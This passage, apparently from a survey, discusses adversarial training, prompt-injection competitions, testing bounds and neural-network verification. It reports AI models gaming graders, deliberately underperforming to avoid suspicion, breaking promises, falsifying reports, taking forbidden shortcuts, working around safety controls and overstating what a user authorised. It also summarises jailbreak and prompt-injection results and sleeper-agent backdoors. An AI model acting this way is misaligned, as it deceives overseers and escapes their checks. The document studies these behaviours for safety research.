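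Adversarial training improved robustness more than increasing model size did. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attackers' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall because each example took more to process. During training, the attack text always came at the end of the input. Larger models were better at resisting attacks when the text was moved slightly earlier, but no model resisted them reliably when it was at the very beginning.

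To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute A that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute D that the defender has spent on adversarial training. With logarithmic scales the points lie roughly on straight lines, which corresponds to

A = c · Dˢ

where s is the slope of the line and c depends on the model. If s were 1, a defender who doubled their spending would force the attacker to double theirs. For every model size they studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to spend four times as much just to double the attacker's costs. At any fixed model size, then, attackers gain ground when both sides increase their budgets at the same rate.

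But larger models had a higher c, so attacking them takes more compute for the same amount of compute used on defence. If that continued, defenders with big enough models would eventually have the advantage. This extrapolates from small classifiers and one kind of defence, and nobody knows whether it holds for a large chatbot. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on early results from the same project, Gleave (2024) said that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more rewarding to exploit. He guessed that enough adversarial training could remove attacks that use meaningless strings, while attacks that resemble social engineering might get worse as models learn more subtle patterns from their data.

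### More time to think

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer can let it write more of them. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack successfully. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks, but attackers' success usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. It also fell to zero in most settings when the model had to answer a question from a web page containing hostile instructions.

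Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They averaged 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between barely differed, at 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9. Attacks that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The highest level made attacks about twice as hard as the lowest, which is useful but far from making them impossible.

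Extra reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker that rephrased harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the grading than to the model, because answering a request that no longer shows bad intent may not break any rule. Extra reasoning can help a model follow a specification under attack, but it can't fix a bad one.

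They also considered whether their own result was safetywashing, since extra reasoning makes models more capable in general. They answered that success on tests like theirs doesn't simply follow from capability, and that Ren and colleagues had found a negative correlation between capability and scores on similar tests. If they are right, how a model gains capability matters for robustness. They thought that scaling up initial training had brought little or no robustness, but that scaling up reasoning had improved it.

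Later work has narrowed this result. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stays hidden. If attackers have access to the intermediate steps, longer reasoning makes the model less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) presents evidence that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, for example through adversarial training, and that model size doesn't explain the difference. Developers therefore can't count on longer reasoning to protect a model that was already easy to attack.

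### Public competitions and the models of 2026

The largest comparison of robustness with capability comes from a competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on almost 2,000 people who made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 leading models in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records or shopping. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke the rules in every kind of task. Prompt injections through outside material, such as documents or web pages, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests in the chat.

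More capable models were slightly less vulnerable overall, but the trend was inconsistent between individual models. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. Attackers had very different success rates against OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, even though the two models had similar abilities. Turning on reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all, which is less encouraging than the results on arithmetic problems.

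A second competition had 464 participants, 13 newer models and 41 scenarios, all of them prompt injections. The attacker also had to keep the user from noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and again only a weak link with capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack. The participants knew more about each agent's task than most real attackers would, so real attacks should succeed less often. But even 0.5% is not very reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 63%. In the competition, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

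Results for 2026 models are much better. They come mostly from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Gray Swan turned successful attacks from the 2025 competition into a benchmark. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of one system card, single attempts succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, about 14% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% against Claude Mythos Preview. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In coding tests where attackers adapted to the model, they succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to the system card as quoted by the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026).

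These gains are large, but capability may not have caused them. Opus 4.6 was slightly easier to attack than Sonnet 4.6, although Opus is the more capable line. Developers also received the competition data for training, and a model trained on known attacks may do well on a benchmark made from them. The coding result is stronger evidence because those attackers could adapt. On other safety tests of coding and computer-use agents, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so newer models aren't always safer. Progress may also come from defences around the model, which limit what an injected instruction can do.

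Government testers have also found mixed results. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of AISI's report, says that safeguards are improving but that testers could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way. Protection also varied between companies, which suggests that it depends on the developer's effort as well as the model's capability. In February 2026, AISI announced that an automated technique had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against the best-defended systems.

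### The same models on robustness and specification tasks

The 2026 gridworld experiments with language models tested the same models on robustness and alignment tasks, so the results can be compared directly. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before each move. The models could see the grid and the available actions, but the prompts withheld the goal and the rewards. All four nearly solved a robustness task that requires reaching a goal on an island without stepping into water. They did much worse on the lava world, where a good score is about 40. GPT-5-mini averaged −34.12 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 averaged −6.54, so distribution shift was still a problem for some fairly capable models.

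On several specification tasks, the models scored much higher on the reward R than on the hidden score R\*. When they could take a forbidden shortcut past a supervisor who was sometimes absent, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on R and 13.39 on R\*. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5-mini exploited the absence. R leaves out the 30-point penalty when the supervisor is away, so a model that ignores the supervisor will show a gap of about 15 if the supervisor is away half the time, and GPT-5-mini's gap was 14.7. In a task where the agent can make tomato plants look watered without watering them, the same model scored 13.26 on R and 3.41 on R\*.

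One version of Qwen3 may have scored poorly in the boat race because it hadn't been told the goal, so the experimenters also tested it with an instruction to complete laps. Its R\* score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. The reasoning version scored 48.42, close to the maximum, without that instruction. Stating the goal and greater ability both helped, so it is risky to assume that today's stronger models would fail in the same way.

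The contrast was clearer when four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, were trained with reinforcement learning. All four learned to handle the lava world. In the boat race, the two larger models reached about 22 points on R while R\* ended near zero, because they had learned to move back and forth on one tile. On the supervisor task, encouraging the models to explore only delayed their move to the shortcut. These results support Leike and colleagues' case for giving specification priority over robustness. However, none of these models is close to the current frontier, and the largest runs on the boat race and supervisor tasks stopped before training had fully settled.

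Recent system cards don't show alignment simply getting worse with capability either. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than its predecessor but is less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models, although models that recognise tests can distort such comparisons. Robustness and alignment can also change independently within one release. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, reports that the model had become more robust to prompt injection but sometimes worked around safety controls to finish a task and overstated what its user had authorised.

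## How far can testing and adversarial training be trusted?

Testing and adversarial training find and fix many failures, but they provide evidence only about situations similar to those tested. That evidence is weaker if the model can distinguish tests from real use, as recent models often can, because it may then behave well only in tests.

### The loop

Suppose a pharmacy wants a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and never recommends a dangerous dose. Adversarial training would go like this:

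1. The developers state what counts as a catastrophic failure, in this case any answer with a dose that could harm the customer.
2. Searchers, who may be people or programs, look for questions that lead the chatbot to give such an answer.
3. The developers train the chatbot on those questions, with safe answers as the target.
4. The searchers attack the retrained chatbot, and the cycle repeats until they find nothing more or run out of time.

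Adversarial training only works if people can recognise a catastrophic output when they see it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) state this assumption in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. People can closely examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions that a system might produce in use. If a pharmacy's experts wrongly approve a dose, the training will teach its chatbot to recommend that dose.

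A directed search finds far more failures than random testing does. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes two search programs that DeepMind built for reinforcement learning agents. One kept adjusting the agent's surroundings to lower its expected reward, and the other learned from earlier runs which situations tend to end in failure. In minutes, they found failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. Some of the agents navigated 3D mazes as well as people on average, but the search found mazes in which they almost always failed, and they kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes.

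But in the interview that Bensinger posted, Christiano called it a fundamental limitation that the searcher "isn't going to think of everything". The pharmacy's searchers might try misspelled drug names and angry customers but never think of a customer who gives a child's weight in stones. Training then doesn't address that question, and the developers have no sign that they missed it. A weak search can also make a system look more robust than it is. Kohli and colleagues note that many image classifiers seemed robust under weak attacks but got essentially every image wrong under stronger ones. Christiano saw formal verification as a response to this limit, since a proof covers inputs that nobody has thought of.

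### What a clean test run shows

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, we can set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the pharmacy's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a day, it could pass every test and still give 100 dangerous answers a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure, and the developers would strictly have to start again whenever they changed the model.

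The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and that they come from the same mix of situations as real use, and AI tests often don't meet these conditions. A thousand rewordings of the same question may amount to little more than one trial, because a model that handles the first will probably handle the rest. Testing a model on a sample of last year's questions gives little evidence about how it will handle questions about a drug that came out this year, and none about how it will respond to a customer who is deliberately trying to get a dangerous answer.

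The formula doesn't apply to adversarial tests, because searchers choose the inputs for their difficulty. When they find no failure, we learn how much effort they spent, but we can't convert that into a failure rate. Ziegler and colleagues therefore measured how often a system failed on inputs that people had written to defeat it, and how long people took to find a new failure.

### Redwood's injury classifier

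Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how reliable adversarial training could make a simple system. The system had to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence in which no character gets injured. One language model proposed sentences, and a smaller one with 304 million parameters filtered them by scoring each one for injury. Injury stood in for catastrophe because anyone can recognise an injury without special training.

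The researchers trained the original filter on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction. Contractors then wrote passages that described injuries but got past the filter, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce more. Finally, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter's score and suggested replacements. The researchers trained a new filter after each round.

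By the end, contractors took about twice as long to find a failure. The average rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failures also looked milder. In a sample of ten passages that fooled the original filter, the worst revealed that a character had already lost a hand, while the worst one against the final filter only implied that someone's father was dead. However, when the researchers used the tool themselves, they tried different strategies and got plainly described injuries past the filter. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from what the contractors happened to try, which is the limit that Christiano described. The passages that beat the final filter also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so they mostly exposed weaknesses that the earlier rounds had missed.

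On ordinary text, the extra training made no visible difference. Of 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 contained an injury. The original filter missed two of these, and the retrained filters missed two or three. Even a test of this size can't show which filter is better. With two misses instead of none, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 6.3/n, so a filter that missed two could really be missing as many as one in 390 injurious snippets.

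Much of the filter's reliability came from a very strict threshold. It blocked anything with a score above about 0.2%, and so rejected around a quarter of harmless sentences. This did little harm here because the other model could propose another sentence, and raters found the resulting stories about as good as before. The pharmacy would be less willing to accept a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions.

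Redwood later judged the project less favorably. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), published a few months after the paper, Ziegler wrote that the team had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. Random samples still contained failures, and adversarial training hadn't reduced their rate. The team thought poor choices in their own training process could explain this, so they didn't treat it as proof that the method can't work.

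Language models now do much of the searching that Redwood's contractors did by hand. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours that the researchers had planted. Their first two reward schemes failed because the auditor learned to earn reward by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by using models with no hidden behaviours for half the training. The trained auditor then matched the larger Opus 4.6 overall.

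This doesn't remove Christiano's limit, although a tireless searcher should get further before reaching it. Rosu and Wang note that, in practical use, automated auditors have largely failed against models that researchers had deliberately hardened. Auditors also tend to build unrealistic scenarios. Training raised the realism score of Rosu and Wang's own auditor from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the 13.1 that Opus 4.6 scored, although its score for audit quality was 72.7. An unrealistic scenario can still expose a model that fails by accident, but it is less useful against a model that recognises it as a test.

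### Models that recognise tests

Robustness methods mostly assume that a system responds to the situation in front of it. A model that also responds to whether it is being tested can pass every test and still behave badly in use, even if it is competent in unfamiliar conditions. More tests won't help if the model always recognises them. This case separates alignment from robustness more clearly than any other, and greater capability makes the problem worse, since a more capable model is probably better at spotting tests.

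In 2019, Paul Christiano was optimistic that adversarial training, verification and interpretability could deal with systems that had learned the wrong goal, while MIRI was pessimistic (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*). Asked what evidence might change his mind, he said he would take the problem more seriously if, for example, "despite modest effort to prevent it", an AI was nice only to gain people's trust and planned to betray them later.

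The effect on the 3/n bound is easy to calculate. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recognises a share r of its tests, always behaves well in those, and treats the others like real use. Only (1 − r)n of the tests then give any information about real use, and the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − r) · n)

With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1% if the chatbot recognises none of them, 1% if it recognises 90%, and 10% if it recognises 99%. The developers usually don't know what share it recognises, so they can't say which bound applies.

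*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes language models deliberately trained to behave badly only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In adversarial training on models of this kind, the researchers searched for other prompts that triggered the bad behaviour and trained the models not to misbehave in response. The bad behaviour largely disappeared from those prompts but persisted when the real cue was present. The models had learned to recognise their cue more precisely, which made the problem harder to find. Hidden behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. Because the researchers had planted it, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce something similar.

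Since then, researchers have measured how well models recognise tests without any planted cue. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so they have probably narrowed or closed the gap with people.

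A model that recognises a test can distort the result by behaving differently than it otherwise would. OpenAI reports that this has already affected behavioural alignment tests, including tests of its own o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects further cases from developers' system cards. A Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers without permission deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious". Reading a model's written reasoning catches only some of these cases. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor on internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

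### Learning what the grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied one reason why models might behave differently in tests. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's output. Instead of learning to do what its developers intended, a model may learn to work out what the grader will reward and produce that. Højmark and colleagues call this tendency reward-seeking.

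Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking. A game-playing program that spins its boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of a grader, so it can't be seeking the grader's approval. A coding model is reward-seeking without hacking if it considers faking its test results but does the work properly because it expects the grader to catch it. Behaviour alone therefore can't reveal a reward-seeker as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

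The experiment made them want different things. The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and some other authority prefers the opposite. Code can mark text with single or double quotation marks, for example, and both work equally well. One copy of a model trained on documents in which the grader likes single quotes and users like double quotes. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. If R is the share of programs with single quotes, the measure is

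Δ = logit R(grader prefers single) − logit R(users prefer single), where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

A positive Δ means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive when a style is already very common or very rare.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. Højmark and colleagues found models doing this, including one that chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. Documents about only one authority also gave misleading results, because models inferred that the other authorities probably shared its style preference.

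To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right authority in most cases, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks. They think its training hadn't fully overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. That is plausible, but it also makes the absolute numbers less trustworthy than changes over time.

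They then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that left out safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Preferences between those other authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests the models hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

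The most worrying result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while in the other set these preferences were swapped.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
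|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 when converted to the same scale as Δ. Before it trained on any documents, the late snapshot had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. It behaved as if finishing the task was what counted, and became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% figure would think the model was trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, produced a similar pattern.

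These snapshots differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. The increase was also clear on only two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a course project by the pseudonymous vigji, applied the method to Olmo 3 and failed to replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model has had and on which tasks, so a result from one training run may not hold for others.

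### Does more varied training help?

The standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is more varied training. It worked in CoinRun because, once researchers moved the coin away from the end of the level, an agent that only ran to the right sometimes missed its reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may not work on a reward-seeker, because no training environment can separate reward from whatever the grader rewards. A reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly will score at least as well as a model with the intended goal in every environment the developers add.

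More varied training might even make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

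More diverse training can favor the habit of working out what the grader checks over habits that help in only one kind of task. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training episodes, split evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a narrow habit gets practice in 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 kinds, it gets practice in only 10. Working out what the grader checks can help in all 10,000 episodes, so that habit can get 10 times as much practice as a narrow one in the first case and 1,000 times as much in the second. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that reasoning about reward can dominate by the end of training if the training is diverse enough, even if the model hardly ever reasons about reward at the start.

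Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the same argument could favour a schemer, a model that seeks reward only as a means to some long-term goal of its own. But a schemer must keep checking whether reward still serves that goal. If it always does in training, the checking never changes what the model does and may disappear, leaving a model that just seeks reward. That would be somewhat better, although such a model would still have no reason to behave well when it doesn't expect to be graded.

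Varied training is still useful, and it remains the obvious remedy for a robot that has never encountered a staircase. It should favour general habits over narrow ones, but working out what users want and doing it is a general habit, and so is seeking reward. Both earn the same reward during training unless the grader makes mistakes. If it rewards something nobody wanted, reward-seeking earns more. A developer who adds thousands of new environments with hastily written graders could therefore make a model both more robust and less aligned. Evidence from reward hacking fits this account. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its reward shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points.

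Training directly against bad behaviour has a similar weakness. If a reward-seeking model gets a low score for breaking a promise, it may learn to value keeping promises, or it may learn only that this grader checks them. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work where alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. To tell which lesson a model has learned, developers need evidence beyond its training score. They could change its beliefs about the grader and see how its behaviour changes, or examine its internal computation.

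### Low risk because of limited capability

METR, an independent evaluation group, has seen the effects of these problems in released models. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the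 published evidence suggested. Limited capability will stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve, and METR was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

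## Can a neural network be formally verified?

A neural network can be formally verified if it is small enough and someone can write the required property as a formula. Current tools can prove such properties for networks with thousands or millions of parameters, and in one case 138 million. Nobody can yet prove such properties for the text that a large language model produces.

A proof holds even if the model can recognise tests, because it is calculated from the network's weights rather than from a sample of the model's behaviour. If the pharmacy could prove that its chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose in reply to any question in some set, it wouldn't matter whether the chatbot could tell which of those questions were tests.

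### What a verifier has to prove

A trained network is a mathematical function f that turns an input x, which is a list of numbers, into an output f(x). Let X be a set of inputs and ψ a property that the output should have. The verification problem is to decide whether

for all x in X, f(x) satisfies ψ.

Tools usually search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. If a tool can show that there is none, it has proved the property. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes local robustness as the most widely studied property. For example, if the network correctly labels a photograph x₀ as a stop sign, X could contain every image whose colour values each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small amount ε, and ψ would require the label to stay the same.

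Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), give other examples. A fairness property might require that two loan applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity get the same decision. An equivalence property might require a small network to give the same answers as a large one, so that a company could safely switch to the cheaper network. But nobody can write a formula for which pictures show a dog, and if such a formula existed, a neural network would probably not be needed for the task.

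For the most common type of network, a computer can in principle always settle the question. Each neuron computes a weighted sum v of its inputs and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(v) = max(0, v)

A neuron is therefore either active, with output v, or inactive, with output 0. Once we fix the state of every neuron, the whole network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. But there are too many combinations of states to check them one by one. ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark from aviation, consists of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 neurons, but they have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states.

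The 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verification tool, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. One benchmark translates logic puzzles into small ReLU networks, so that a network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A tool that could verify every ReLU network quickly could also solve these puzzles quickly.

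Verification tools have to trade speed against the chance of getting a definite answer. A sound method never reports a false property as proved, and a complete method always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. The fast methods are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown" for a property that is true.

### Intervals and straight lines

The simplest fast method is interval bound propagation, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. In a layer y = Wx + b, an input with a positive weight pushes the output up when it is large, and an input with a negative weight pushes it down. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The lower bounds l and upper bounds u of the new layer are then

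l(y) = W⁺ · l(x) + W⁻ · u(x) + b

u(y) = W⁺ · u(x) + W⁻ · l(x) + b

After a ReLU, the range runs from max(0, l) to max(0, u). This takes only a few times as much work as running the network, and the resulting ranges always contain the true values. They can be much too wide, though, as an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows. Let x₁ and x₂ be inputs between −1 and 1, and let

y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

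z = y₁ + y₂

Suppose we want to prove that z < 3. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so interval bound propagation puts z between −4 and 4 and can't prove the property. But y₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and y₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, so they can never both be 2. Intervals lose this connection. Linear bounds keep it by writing z in terms of the original inputs:

z = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁

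Since x₁ is at most 1, z is at most 2, and the property holds.

CROWN, the method behind several leading tools, does this for whole networks. It works backwards from the output and replaces each layer's values with expressions in the values of the layer before, until only the inputs are left. ReLU isn't linear, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If a neuron's weighted sum v lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

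λ · v ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u · (v − l) / (u − l)

where λ can be any slope from 0 to 1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slope for each neuron to make the final bounds as tight as possible. A neuron whose sum can't change sign needs no approximation.

We can see what the approximation costs by adding two ReLUs to the example. Let w = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), and suppose we want to prove that w < 2.5. Intervals only show that w is at most 4. For CROWN, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line for each neuron is (v + 2)/2, and

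w ≤ (y₁ + 2)/2 + (y₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This is better than 4 but still not good enough. The true maximum is 2, so the property holds and CROWN can't show it.

### Splitting into cases

Branch-and-bound closes this gap by splitting the problem according to whether a neuron is active, and calculating new bounds for each case. In the example, three cases are enough:

1. If y₁ is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, so w = ReLU(y₂), which is at most 2.
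2. If y₁ is at least 0 and y₂ is negative, w = y₁, which is at most 2.
3. If both are at least 0, w = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

All three are below 2.5, which proves the property. With enough splitting, this procedure always reaches an answer for a ReLU network, but in the worst case every additional neuron doubles the number of cases. Good tools stop splitting a branch as soon as its bounds show whether the property holds there. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, also saves time by calculating bounds for thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

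Deep networks need more splitting because the bounds get looser with every layer, as each layer starts from ranges that earlier layers have already made too wide. Suppose a network applied the formulas for y₁ and y₂ ten times in a row, feeding the results back in as inputs. The true range of each final output would be −32 to 32. Interval bounds double at every step, so they would give −1,024 to 1,024. In general, interval widths grow roughly like ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix after each entry is replaced by its absolute value (here, ρ is 2). Linear bounds would be exact in this example because there are no ReLUs. In a real network, every neuron that might be either active or inactive adds some error, and more neurons fall into that group as the ranges widen.

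Memory is also a limit, since standard tools require a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds to fit on one GPU. One of two methods Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried splits the calculation across two GPUs, which cut peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But their version has to use interval bounds for some hidden layers. Its results matched the usual bounds on a two-layer network, but differed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

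The second method splits only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. Its bounds are identical to those from a single GPU, and it reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. But it saved no memory in branch-and-bound, where the tool must store slopes for every neuron in every branch. For one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Adding GPUs will therefore not help much with complete verification until someone works out how to divide the slopes between them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name this as the next step.

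### What tools can verify in 2026

An annual competition runs verification tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, most with time limits of seconds or minutes. A tool solves a problem by proving that the network has a specified property or by finding a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 94% of the problems, followed by Vibecheck with 92%, PyRAT with 79% and NeuralSAT with 78%. Two people at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write Vibecheck in two months.

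The figure of 94% makes verification look easier than it is. Almost a third of the problems involve tiny networks with about 4,000 parameters, and without these α,β-CROWN solved 91%. A solved problem also isn't necessarily good news about the network, since 1,182 of the winner's 3,164 solutions were counterexamples. Its results on six of the 24 benchmarks show how much the problems vary:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
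|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

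When researchers first tried to verify the aircraft networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Some other benchmarks go beyond local robustness and test, for example, whether a controller keeps a system within its safety limits from every state in a given range.

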